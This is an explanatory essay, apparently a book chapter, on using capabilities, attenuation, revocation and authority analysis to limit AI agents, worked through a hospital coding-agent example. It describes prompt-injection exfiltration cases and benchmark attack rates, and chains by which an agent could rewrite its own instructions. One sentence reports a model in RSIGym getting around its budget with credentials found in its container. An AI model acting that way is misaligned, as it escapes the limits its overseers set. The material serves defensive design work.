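4. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
5. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to SYSX, found that it could, and let it overwrite the billing records.

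Hardy found a problem with every way of fixing this by having the compiler check file names. Refusing every file in another directory would block a useful feature. Refusing SYSX would block people who had a right to write there. Refusing only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when someone else gave the compiler an extra permission.

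Hardy concluded that the compiler was running with permissions from two sources. It used its own permission to write statistics and was supposed to use the user's permission to write debugging output, but it had no way to specify which permission the operating system should apply to each file. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two. Some programs soon needed more than two, and the rules for opening a file grew until they contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

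The hospital could repeat this mistake. Suppose the test runner writes its report to whatever file the caller names, and can write to the folder of scoring tests because it stores past timings there. The task system is allowed to run the tests but not change them. If it names one of the tests as the report file, the test runner overwrites that test, and the enforcement point detects only a permitted run of the test runner.

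### Doors without keys

Miller and colleagues call the compiler's kind of permission *ambient authority*, authority that a program uses without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Unix files work this way, because a program names a file without presenting credentials.

Capabilities remove the ambiguity because each one names a resource and carries the right to use it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file and nothing else in SYSX. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. A user without access to the billing records has no capability for them to pass, and typing the file's name doesn't give the compiler access. The hospital's test runner would accept a capability for the report file instead of a name, and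 the task system can't supply one that allows writing to the tests.

Giving a program separate permissions is not quite enough to stop it from using the wrong one for a request. Miller and colleagues point out that it could still try each permission until one worked. The program has to keep track of what each permission is for, which is easier when the permission arrives with the request that needs it.

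### Creating, narrowing and ending capabilities

The main operations on capabilities, with an example of each from the hospital, are:

| Operation | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creating | A trusted component issues a capability | The harness issues the task system's grants |
| Passing on | A holder gives a capability to another program | The system lets the test runner write to a report file |
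| Attenuating | A holder passes on a narrower version | A subagent gets three files out of the whole repository |
| Expiring | The capability stops working after a set time or number of uses | All the grants end after three days |
| Revoking | Someone ends the capability early | The engineer cancels the job on the second day |

Attenuation has a simple formal rule. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a grant by its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the operations it permits, the destinations that data may reach, and a *depth*, which limits how many more times the permission can change hands. A parent grant *p* can produce a child grant *c* only if

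data(*c*) ⊆ data(*p*), operations(*c*) ⊆ operations(*p*), destinations(*c*) ⊆ destinations(*p*), and depth(*c*) < depth(*p*),

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The child's purpose must also fall within the parent's. Each step can only keep or narrow what came before, so the last program in a chain can't hold anything that the first one lacked. The depth falls at every step, so a grant with a depth of 3 can pass through at most three more hands. A holder with a depth of 0 can't pass anything on.

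In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent delegates the formatting to a subagent. The contract contains an instruction for whoever formats it to send the restrictive covenants to an outside address. The subagent has permission only to transform text and send it to the user, so the monitor blocks it from sending anything to the outside address. If the first agent tries to include that address in the subagent's permissions, the request fails before the subagent starts work.

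Tran-Truong and colleagues tested two openly available models on 45 cases with planted instructions. One model proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 cases and the other in 44, and the monitor blocked every attempt. In 90 separate, longer runs, the monitor cut the rate of leaks from 84 to 20 per cent, and the agents still finished every task. The researchers also prove that no monitor of this kind can stop every leak, because a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what passes through it can't prevent leaks to a destination that the agent may use and outsiders can observe.

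Revoking a grant in DelegateGuard also revokes every grant derived from it. Agents often queue work. Without this rule, if the hospital's engineer cancelled the job while a subagent's work was still queued, the subagent would start later with working permissions.

### Can anyone take a capability back?

Critics have long argued that capabilities are easy to pass on and almost impossible to withdraw. Miller and colleagues concede part of this criticism, agreeing that once a program holds a capability, nobody else can remove it, not even the resource's creator.

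Capability systems can make access revocable by routing it through a go-between. Suppose a hospital wants a contractor's program to read its test records for a while. The hospital creates a *forwarder*, a small program that relays requests to the records, and gives the contractor's program a capability for the forwarder only. The hospital keeps the ability to turn the forwarder off. When it does, the contractor's program still holds its capability but can no longer use it to reach the records. Any program to which the contractor passed the capability loses access too. Redell described this method in 1974.

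The critics also argued that nobody could confine a capability to a group of programs, because any holder could give it to anyone. In the systems Miller and colleagues defend, a program needs a capability to reach another program, so it can pass capabilities only to programs it can already reach. The hospital keeps the task system from sharing its access with an outside program by never connecting the two, directly or through other programs. Karger, whom Miller and colleagues quote as a critic of capability systems, acknowledged in 1988 that KeyKOS, the operating system Hardy worked on, did confine programs.

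Some of the critics had offered proofs. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro trace the error in those proofs to the assumption that a system controls access only by changing who has access to what. A forwarder controls access by how it handles each request, so an analysis that makes this assumption leaves forwarders out.

The objections do hold for one design, in which a capability is only a string of characters, like a password, and its holder can copy it anywhere that data can go. Boebert's influential 1984 argument relied on such copying. In his example, one program writes a capability into a file as if it were ordinary data, and a program with access to secrets reads it there and uses it to leak them. The attack fails on a machine that keeps capabilities and data apart, for example with the extra bit that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

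Peter Gutmann of the University of Auckland was unimpressed by the replies, writing in a 2015 post to a cryptography mailing list that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions could "demolish" any myth. He suggested "Communism Myths Demolished" as a sequel. This is a little unfair, because Miller and colleagues cite working systems for both replies. But his criticism partly applies to AI agents, which often get their access as strings of text. A language model can copy any string it has read into any message it writes, so the critics are right about an agent with a password in its files.

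### A subagent for two hours

The hospital's table of eight acts left one open, in which the system hands work to a second AI. The current list has no grant for this, so the request would fail. The hospital could add grant 13, which lets the system start subagents that can read program code and use some of its processor time. Under this grant, a subagent can't start others, and the harness chooses its model. The last condition settles the question of which second AI the system may use. (Starting a full copy of itself raises further problems.)

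Suppose the slow query seems to be in one of three files. The system starts a subagent with read access to those files, 5 of the system's 40 CPU-hours and two hours to use them.

| Request from the subagent | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read one of the three files | Allowed | The system passed this on |
| Read a fourth file | Refused | The system may read it but did not pass this on |
| Rewrite the slow query | Refused | The subagent has only read access |
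| Read real patient records | Refused | The system had no such access to pass on |
| Start another subagent | Refused | The subagent's depth is 0 |
| Read one of the three files after two hours | Refused | The access has expired |
| Report its findings to the system | Allowed | The harness provides this channel |

Zhang explains that in Agent libOS, a budget limits how much permitted work may run but doesn't permit any work by itself. The subagent can use its 5 CPU-hours to search the three files, but it can't run the profiler unless the system also passes on permission to do so. One processor core delivers only 2 CPU-hours in two hours, so the subagent would need at least three cores to use all 5.

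The harness also has to add up what the subagents use, or ten subagents with 5 CPU-hours each could use 50 hours from a budget of 40. Agent libOS counts each use against the process that made it and every process above it. If a subagent with 5 CPU-hours uses 3, it has 2 left, and the system's remaining budget also falls by 3.

The last row of the table is the weakest point. A comment planted in one of the files could reach the task system through the subagent's report, and the task system can write code. Under *AgentCap*'s rule, messages carry no permissions, so the task system can still respond to the report only in ways its own grants allow.

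### A ban on subagents

The hospital could instead forbid subagents by leaving grant 13 out, or by setting the system's own depth to 0. This is simpler and gives the enforcement point fewer programs to check. But the system then has to read the three files itself. If one contains planted instructions, they reach a program that can write code and run scripts, whereas the subagent can only read and report.

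A ban on subagents, like the ban on self-improvement, would need a definition of what it covers. For example, a script that reads the three files and ranks the queries by likely cost does much of a subagent's work without a language model. Under the allowlist, it hardly matters whether the script counts as a subagent, because its permissions can't exceed the system's either way.

A ban is the better choice if the harness can't narrow permissions, and many can't by default. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, all popular frameworks for building agents. They found no built-in way to limit the permissions one agent passes to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, checks credentials better, but its July 2026 rules don't narrow permissions at each handover.

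Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated a hijacked subagent 2,000 times in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. It could reach all 8,100 with its parent's credentials, but only 1.5 on average with narrowed ones. This difference follows almost entirely from the set-up, because a subagent with permission for one or two actions can't reach any others. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells software of this kind.

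### When the holder is a language model

In Hardy's solution, the compiler's code determines which permissions it passes on, and an engineer can read that code beforehand. A language model has no such code to read. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also points out that each agent in a chain of handovers is another place to attack. Something outside the model therefore has to enforce the narrowing of permissions.

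That check ensures that a subagent gets no more permissions than its parent has, which may still be too many. A task system that handed over all its permissions because that was easiest would pass the check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that an agent should pass on only the resources that the smaller task requires. It also suggests "meta-permissions", which are rules about what an agent may grant to others. An agent may use a permission well but judge poorly which other agents should have it, in which case it could consult an outside verifier.

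Grant 13 contains a simple rule of this sort. The system may choose which files the subagent reads, but it can't give it write access. A subagent that needs only three files could still get read access to the whole code folder, and the hospital would probably accept that risk.

### Signed tokens

*AgentCap* grants and checks permissions outside the model. For each tool call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a signed token, and a separate gateway checks the token before the call goes through. In its banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The token names its holder and session, so another agent can't use a copy, which largely answers the objection about passwords.

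An agent can pass a token to a subagent for the same action on the same resource. The new token can't have a larger budget or a longer lifetime, and its depth must be lower. Requiring the same resource is stricter than DelegateGuard's rule, but less convenient. An agent could not turn a token for reading the whole repository into one for reading three files, so the hospital's policy would have to list files or folders as separate resources. When a subagent uses its token, the gateway checks the chain of tokens back to the first and refuses the call if anyone has revoked one of them.

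The developers tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. The last column shows the drop in completion of ordinary tasks when there was no attack.

| Model and benchmark | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Fall in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
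| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only asked for a certain text in the agent's answer, which a check on tool calls can't catch. Others used details that the policy had failed to protect. The developers also ran Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, where it completed 68 per cent of ordinary tasks and AgentCap completed 78 per cent. But AgentCap had an advantage because people had written its policies for these tasks beforehand. The evidence on subagents is thinner and comes from small controlled tests, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a passed-on permission or reuse it in an unrelated session.

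AgentCap also revokes permissions automatically. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8, and every refusal or suspicious outcome multiplies it by 0.7. Three in a row lower it to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. The agent loses its write permissions after the second and all its permissions after the third. This could backfire at the hospital, where the job required reading the database's configuration but the list didn't allow it, because an agent that sensibly tried three times would lose all its permissions.

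### Capabilities that a compiler checks

A programming language can enforce the same limits before any code runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a tool in which an agent writes short programs in the language Scala instead of calling tools directly. Every value in Scala has a *type*, which the compiler uses to check how a program may use that value. In TACIT, the type also records which capabilities the value can reach. The compiler rejects any program that tries to use a capability its types don't declare.

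Capabilities in TACIT can expire without a timer. A program requests access to a folder and receives a capability that works only inside one block of code. If the code would keep the capability, or a function that uses it, after the block ends, the compiler rejects the program, so it does not run.

Sensitive data arrives in a wrapper. A program can transform the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities, so these functions can't write to a file or send anything over the network. An agent can have a trusted local model summarise a secret report and save the summary to a protected file without seeing the report or the summary.

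Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of secrets. They tried planted instructions 120 times and asked for the secrets directly 11 times, sometimes under a false identity. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 of the 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11, but neither leaked anything with it. The extra rules did little harm to performance. On a benchmark of customer service tasks, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls, and on software repairs the one model they tested fell from 43.3 to 41.7 per cent.

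CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), attaches capabilities to data as labels that record where each piece came from and restrict where it may go. A separate interpreter enforces these labels while the agent runs. Odersky and colleagues argue that a label is lost once the labelled value enters the model's conversation as ordinary text. TACIT avoids this by never showing protected text to the agent's model. On AgentDojo's standard tasks, TACIT blocked every planted instruction but one, and its developers report that it completed roughly as many tasks as CaMeL.

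TACIT's guarantee doesn't cover outside programs that the agent starts or information that leaks through timing. The timing gap is a problem for the hospital if it wants the system to run queries on wrapped patient records, because the system would need each query's running time, which depends on the records. Odersky and colleagues expect that an agent could pass some of its capabilities to a subagent and that the compiler would reject any subagent code that went beyond them, but they have not yet fully evaluated this.

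### Using a key without seeing it

Some permissions depend on a secret, such as the key that a model provider requires with every request. Whoever has the key can use it for anything the provider allows, so if the hospital gives the system a copy, the system gets all of the key's permissions. In RSIGym, Claude Opus 5 got around its budget with login details it found in its own container.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) keeps the secret in a *broker*, a separate program on the same machine. The agent requests a handle for a particular use, such as sending one kind of request to one address. If the policy allows that use, the agent receives the handle and submits it with the contents of each request. The broker checks the address, format, expiry time and number of uses so far, then adds the secret and sends the request itself. It also removes credentials from the reply. A handle works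 only in the session that requested it, and the hospital could revoke it at any time.

In tests that prompted the agent to reveal a web service's key, both systems that gave the agent the key leaked it every time, and CapSeal never did. In the other security tests, none of the three systems leaked the key for logging in to a remote computer or used a key for something unauthorised. So the results support the claim that CapSeal hides web keys, but they don't show that it prevents misuse better than the alternatives. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request.

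The hospital could put its model provider's key behind such a broker and limit the system to a fixed number of requests to the model the hospital chose. The system and its subagents could then neither copy the key nor switch to another model, though they could still waste their requests.

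## Checking what the permitted steps add up to

The enforcement point checks each request against the hospital's 13 grants separately, which can't show what a series of permitted requests achieves, especially when other programs act on the results.

### Permission and authority

A program's *permissions* are the actions that the rules let it take directly. Its *authority* is everything it can bring about, including through other programs that act on what it does. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) illustrates the difference with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice may write to a computer's password file. Bob may not, but it may send messages to Alice, and Alice writes any text that Bob requests into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file without permission to do so.

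Bob's authority depends on Alice's behaviour as well as on the permissions. If Alice ignored all of Bob's messages, he could not affect the file, but an access matrix would look the same whether she ignored them or acted on them.

Miller points out that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege could mean least permission or least authority, which are very different. So far the hospital has limited only permissions.

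### Three permitted steps

Suppose the hospital has a nightly job, a program that starts by itself at 2 a.m. It runs the newest code on every branch and saves the results in a shared folder. Later, someone who needed a place for the task system's instructions put them in the same folder. This creates a chain:

1. The task system writes code to its branch, which grant 2 permits.
2. The nightly job runs that code with the job's own permissions.
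3. Those permissions include writing to the shared folder, so the code can change the instructions there. The harness loads the changed instructions at the next run.

Grant 11 lets the system read its instructions but not edit them. The enforcement point would refuse a direct edit, but the system never requests one in this chain, so it can rewrite its own instructions without any change to its grants.

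It could do so by accident. The new code might save its timings under a file name that the instructions already use.

Removing any one link would break the chain. The system has to write code, so the hospital can't remove the first link. It could move the instructions to a folder that the nightly job can't write to, which takes a few minutes but protects nothing else in the shared folder. A more thorough fix is to have the job run each branch's code with no more permissions than the program that wrote it.

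### Following each grant to its consequences

An engineer can find such chains with pencil and paper. She lists everything the task system may write to, then every program or person that reads, loads or runs those things, then everything those programs and people may write to. She repeats the last two steps until a round adds nothing new.

| Round | What the task system can now affect | Why |
|---|---|---|
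| 1 | Code on its branch, scripts, notes, one report | Grants 2, 8, 9 and 10 |
| 2 | Test runner, profiler, nightly job, engineer | They run the code or read the report |
| 3 | Test records, shared folder with the instructions, live appointment program | The test runner and the nightly job can write to the first two, and the engineer merges code into the third |
| 4 | Real patient records | The live program reads and writes them |

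The search ends because the hospital has a limited number of programs and files, and each enters the list only once. The search relies on the rule that programs can pass capabilities only to programs they can already reach, which Miller sums up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Anything the search does not find is therefore out of reach, provided the engineer has included every connection.

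The fourth row follows from the job, though it looks alarming. The hospital wants the system's code to end up in the live program, which handles real patients. The search finds this path because it assumes that every program and person along the way might do anything their permissions allow, including that an engineer might merge whatever she receives.

Miller compares several ways to estimate what a program might eventually do. Applied to whether the task system could damage the patient records, they work out as follows:

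- *Current permissions:* no. This is trivial to check but unsafe, because it misses every chain.
- *Connections alone:* yes, through the engineer. This is easy to check and safe, but it would also rule out many harmless arrangements.
- *Exact authority:* this depends on what every program and person will actually do, which nobody can work out in general.
- *Connections plus some known behaviour:* no, if the hospital can rely on the engineer to read the code properly before merging it.

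If *A* denotes these sets of possible effects, then *A*(exact) ⊆ *A*(some behaviour) ⊆ *A*(connections alone). An effect missing from a larger set is also missing from the exact one, so the larger sets can safely rule effects out. Miller prefers the set based on some known behaviour because it is the smallest one that is both safe and practical to calculate. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of these estimates, which Miller had described informally.

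The last estimate also distinguishes the hospital's two chains. The chain between the system's code and the patient records includes an engineer, but the one between the code and the instructions includes nobody, so the hospital has to fix the second chain.

### Following information

The search above follows changes, but secrets can travel through chains too. Miller based his distinction on Bishop and Snyder's *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979). In one of its examples, Baker may not read Charlie's file, but both can read and write to a shared mailbox. Baker asks Charlie to copy the file into the mailbox and then reads the copy. Baker still has no permission to read the original and won't see later changes to it.

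The hospital could do this without anyone asking. Suppose the live appointment program writes error messages to a log in the repository, and some of the messages contain patients' names. Grant 1 lets the task system read the repository, so it can read the names.

Bishop and Snyder worked out exactly when their rules let information travel this way. There must be a path from the reader back to the source. At each link, either the item nearer the reader is a program that reads the other item, or the item nearer the source is a program that writes to the other item. Two files in a row block the path because files can't read or write by themselves. In the hospital's case, the task system reads the log, and the live program writes to the log and reads the patient records, so information can travel from the records to the task system.

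A computer can run this test in time proportional to the number of programs, files and permissions. Bishop and Snyder considered their rules a representative sample of the ways information can move, and warned that a real system might allow others.

### Can a right reach the wrong program?

In all the chains so far, the access matrix stays the same. But permissions can also move between programs when programs create files, start other programs and share access. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* whether anyone can tell in advance that a right will never reach a program that should not have it.

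Their model is an access matrix with a fixed set of commands for changing it. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carries out one or more basic operations. These operations can add or remove a right, or create or destroy a program or another object such as a file. In one example, Sam creates two files called Code and Data, then gives Joe the right to run Code and read Data.

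A right *leaks* if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell that did not contain it before. Sam's gift to Joe counts as a leak, so leaks aren't always bad. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing any program the owner trusts from the matrix, then asking whether the right could still spread.

They proved that no method can answer this question for every matrix and every set of commands. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one square at a time. The access matrix can imitate any such machine:

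1. Each square of the tape becomes a program, and each program owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
2. The symbol in a square becomes a right that the program has over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another right of this kind, which belongs to the program for the square that the machine is reading.
4. Each move of the machine becomes a command that checks these rights and replaces them. If the machine needs more tape, the command creates another program.
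5. If the machine reaches its final state, the matching right appears in the matrix for the first time.

A general method for predicting leaks would therefore also predict whether any given Turing machine will ever reach its final state, which no method can do. Harrison and colleagues add that there is at least one protection system for which no method works, even one designed for that system alone.

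The question can be answered for some restricted sets of commands. If every command carries out only one basic operation, a command can't both create an object and give anyone rights to it. Creating more than one new program then doesn't help a right spread, which limits the length of the shortest possible leak. With *g* kinds of right, *s* programs and *o* objects (programs count as objects), Harrison and colleagues put the limit at *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 commands. For the hospital's matrix of four programs and four resources, with rights to read, write and run, this gives 3 × 5 × 9 + 1 = 136. Few real systems are this simple, because even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations.

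Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a mistake in that part of the proof. The proof ignored commands that remove rights, but under the 1976 definition it counts as a leak when a program loses a right and later regains it. Their corrected proof raises the limit somewhat and reaches the same conclusion. They also argue for a more natural definition, under which a leak occurs only when a right appears somewhere it was not at the start. There is still no general method for deciding whether such a leak is possible. If the hospital adopted their definition and withdrew a permission on Tuesday, it would have to treat Tuesday's matrix as the new start. Otherwise, the check would overlook the system regaining that permission.

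Harrison and colleagues also considered systems that can't create anything new. The matrix then has a finite number of possible versions, so a computer could in principle search them all, but this can take far too long. Even the hospital's small matrix has 16 cells with three possible rights in each, which allows 2⁴⁸ versions, or about 281 trillion.

Despite the 1976 result, it may still be possible to show that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compared the result with one about grammars. No method can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but a practical test proves that most programming languages have unambiguous ones. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the 1976 result as applying to every system. They think it shows that designing a set of rules nobody can check is "depressingly easy".

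### Rules that are easy to check

The question is much easier to answer in the *take-grant* model, where designers can't invent their own commands. The model represents a system as a diagram in which arrows labelled with rights connect programs and files. Two rights control how rights pass from one program to another. If Abel has the *take* right over Baker, Abel can acquire any right that Baker has, such as the right to read Baker's file. If Abel has the *grant* right over Baker, Abel can give Baker any right that Abel has. Programs can also create new objects and give up rights.

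In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) gave a method for this kind of system. Its running time is proportional to the system's size, and it works even if programs can create unlimited numbers of new objects. Rights can spread only along chains of take and grant arrows, so a computer can look for those chains instead of trying every possible sequence of commands. These systems are less flexible, because designers have to express all their rules with the same few operations.

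*Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, examined whether the model was useful in practice. With three extensions, the model helped to find security weaknesses in an existing computer system and ways to fix them.

More flexible rules can also be easy to check. In *discretionary access control*, the owners of files decide who else may use them. Li and Tripunitara (2005), in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, called it a "myth" that nobody can check such systems in general. They gave a method for checking one well-known scheme of this type. Doubling the size of the system makes the check take about eight times as long.

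| What the rules allow | Is there a method that always gives an answer? | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any set of commands | No | |
| One operation per command | Yes | Manageable for any one set of commands |
| Nothing new | Yes | Can be impractically long |
| Take and grant | Yes | Proportional to the system's size |
| Li and Tripunitara's discretionary scheme | Yes | Proportional to the cube of the size |

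### A list that stays fixed or narrows

The hospital's list is simpler than any of these systems. Its grants stay fixed for three days, so no command adds a right and no right can leak. The engineer can answer the question by reading the list. The same is true if she may remove grants but not add any.

Each subagent adds a row to the matrix, and passing a file to a subagent counts as a leak in the 1976 sense. But attenuation limits each new row to rights the task system already has, however many subagents it starts.

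Narrowing the list also can't create a new chain, because removing a grant only removes connections. After narrowing it, the hospital needs to search for chains again only if something outside the list has changed, such as the addition of a new nightly job.

This check is harder when the system can obtain more permissions during the job. If the hospital keeps a reserve list of permissions it may grant, such as reading the database's configuration, the engineer should search as though the system already had all of them. She can't do this if a model may propose any new permission. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this an open problem for agents, whose permissions change with each request. They call for policy languages that let people reason about how each new rule changes the agent's overall privilege.

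Progent takes a step in that direction by comparing each proposed policy with the current one. But this shows only whether the permissions have grown. It would not reveal the chain through the nightly job, because neither policy describes what that job does with the system's code.

### Permission to run programs

Grant 9 lets the system run scripts it wrote itself. On most operating systems, a script would have the same access as the account running it. Miller and Shapiro give the example of a Solitaire program, which needs only to draw in its window, respond to the player and perhaps save a game, but could also search the user's email and sell what it finds.

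A capability system handles this more safely. In Miller's model, a component called a *loader* starts a new program from its code and a set of references that its creator supplies. The new program can use those references, but it can't get more by having cleverer code. The hospital's scripts, which run under the task system's own limits, work much the same way.

Even without grant 9, the hospital lets the system run almost any program. Grant 2 lets it write the program code, and grants 4 and 5 let it run the tests and the profiler, which run that code. Because the system writes the appointment program's code, limiting the profiler to that program would not stop the system from training a small model, although earlier it looked as if it would. The test runner and the profiler therefore need the same limits on the code they run as the scripts do.

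With those limits in place, running code gives the system no new access, but it lets the system do any calculation. Miller describes data as "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". A program that can work out a number has that number, even if it is somebody's private key. A permission list can control which files a script reads, which machines it contacts and how much processor time it uses, but not which calculations it does.

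Training the small model that predicts slow queries is one such calculation, and grants 7 and 9 already permit it. The training uses only query timings that the system is allowed to collect from the copy with invented patients. The enforcement point cannot distinguish a training script from a script that averages the timings, because both read one file and write another. To forbid the training, the hospital would have to stop the system from running any code it wrote, including the faster booking program, or reduce its processor time until training became impractical.

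The harness deletes the model along with the scripts folder. The system could keep the model by copying its numbers into the booking program, but an engineer who finds several thousand unexplained numbers there has a good reason to ask about them before merging the code.

### Harmless permissions in combination

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgenticOS* that combinations like these are a basic problem with running agents on ordinary operating systems. Opening a file, connecting to another computer and starting a program are each neutral on their own, but an agent that can do all of them can do almost anything. In one of their examples, an agent may read an internal company service, summarise the results with a model and write a report. Each step is legitimate, but the report may still carry sensitive information out of the company.

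Their proposed operating system would not give agents these general commands. Before starting, an agent must submit a *manifest*, a structured list of the files, websites, tools and outputs that its task requires. The system then creates specific operations for that task, such as fetching one type of data from a named site. An agent whose manifest doesn't mention the network has no command for using it. The system also labels data with its source and checks the labels before any data leaves.

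The main design principle is that the permitted operations, taken together, must not be general-purpose. Zhao and colleagues would let an agent calculate and plan, but not start arbitrary programs. The hospital would replace permission to run scripts with narrower tools, perhaps one that times a single query. The system would lose some flexibility, and the engineer would have to build each tool. The system would still need to test the code it writes, so the hospital would have to run that code somewhere.

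The paper's stated contributions are a design and an analysis of it, not tests of a working system. The nightly job already illustrates the paper's point about combinations, so that point doesn't depend on the rest of the design.

### What a proof can cover

Mathematical proof can establish parts of this with more confidence than testing. The best-known example is seL4, a *microkernel*, which is a very small version of the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor. Zhao and colleagues cite it to show that isolation and access control can be proved for a fairly small body of code.

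A proof about a kernel can show that it enforces the rules people give it, but not that the rules are wise. A kernel with perfect access control would still let the nightly job change the instructions, because the job has permission to write to that folder.

Such guarantees also rest on assumptions. Zhao and colleagues assume that the hardware their design runs on isolates programs from each other, that the kernel is small enough for people to verify or audit closely, and that nobody breaks the cryptography. They also assume that the manifests, policies and human approvals come from a trustworthy source. In the hospital, the careless decision to keep the instructions in a shared folder would violate that last assumption, even though everyone involved meant well.

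Proving something about the agent itself is much harder. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies *corrigibility*, which means that an agent remains open to correction and shutdown. Nayebi proves that if an attacker can modify an agent in any way, no method can decide for every resulting agent whether it will ever stop being corrigible. Like the 1976 proof, this one relies on the fact that no method can predict whether an arbitrary program will finish. If an agent resists shutdown only once some long calculation ends, predicting whether it will resist means predicting whether the calculation ever ends.

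The problem is easier when the agent has a limited number of steps. Nayebi calls this case a "decidable island", where a computer can use random sampling to certify safety in a reasonable time. He adds that a developer could prove the result to an outsider without revealing private details of the agent.

The hospital's system has three days and 40 CPU-hours, so it can also take only a limited number of steps. But Nayebi's result applies to a formal model of an agent, in which the possible situations, actions and rewards are exactly defined. The hospital has no such model of its language model or of the staff who respond to its messages.

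### Checking a list or checking a ban

To check in advance that the system will obey a ban on self-improvement, the hospital would have to predict what the system will do, including after any changes it makes to itself. Nayebi proved that this kind of question has no general answer, and the ban makes it harder by depending on a vague idea of what counts as raising ability.

An exact account of the system's authority would be just as hard to produce, because it also depends on how programs and people behave. With the list, the hospital doesn't need one, because the engineer can follow the connections to find an outer limit on that authority, which holds whatever the model does as long as the enforcement works. Nobody can draw a similar limit around "raising its own ability", which could happen in any file the system can write to and read again later.

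So a list is easier to check, but the engineer's search covers only the connections she knows about. If nobody told her about the nightly job, she would wrongly conclude that the instructions were safe, and nothing would show her the mistake. Before the task starts, she could record for a week which programs open which files on the server and compare the record with her diagram. The record could still miss a job that runs once a month.

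A ban would still cover the rewritten instructions, and someone could spot the change by comparing the file with an older copy, even without knowing about the nightly job.

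## Keeping the limits in force when the system is changed or copied

An engineer who follows every connection from the hospital's 13 grants learns what the task system could affect on the day she checks. The grants were meant for a particular model with particular instructions, tools and notes, and any of these may change within the three days. The supplier may replace the model with a newer version. An updated profiler may send its timings to the manufacturer. The server may crash, and a technician may restore it from Monday's backup. Despite these changes, the list of grants stays the same and the enforcement point keeps approving the same requests.

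Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted old permission checks because the permissions may have changed since. When a system is changed, an old check can be out of date even if the permissions are the same, because the program using them is different.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes two ways for a list to go out of date. An old grant can start to have new effects, as with the updated profiler. The job's needs can also change, even when the model and tools stay the same. For example, a coding agent that moves from testing its work to publishing it now needs to write to a remote server.

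### When to ask for approval again

One way to keep the limits in force is to tie the system's credentials to a fingerprint of its instructions, model, tools and memory, so that any change cancels the credentials until someone approves the system again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes this method as a safeguard for agents that extend themselves. A coding agent that installs a software package can then do anything the package can do, so nobody has approved the agent in its current form. If planted instructions caused the installation, they have widened what the agent can do for the rest of the session.

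A fingerprint of everything would not work for the hospital, because the system's notes are part of its memory and each new note would require fresh approval. The review also suggests asking for approval again only after significant changes, and leaves open whether agents should extend themselves at all outside a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted software.

Zhang and Zhang offer a way to define "significant". Each grant comes with a *transition envelope*, in effect an allowlist of the kinds of change that leave the grant in force. Any other change suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if the system was always allowed to take that action. The table applies their six kinds of change to the hospital, with responses based on those they consider typical.

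| What changes | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The supplier replaces the model | Suspend the grants and test the new model |
| Tools | The profiler starts using the network | Suspend grant 5 until someone checks the new version |
| Helpers | A subagent gets a different model | Approve it as a new subagent with its own narrow grants |
| Stage of the job | Testing ends and the engineer prepares to merge the code | Withdraw the permissions needed only for testing |
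| Trusted text | A comment from the code ends up in the notes | Record its source and review it before any high-impact action |
| Enforcement | Someone switches off the log | Stop all work |

The hospital would put new notes and scripts inside the envelope, since the job depends on them. It may find the first two rows harder to apply, because a supplier can change a model it hosts without telling the hospital, and a tool can keep its name and description while the service behind it changes.

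### A ceiling that good results can't raise

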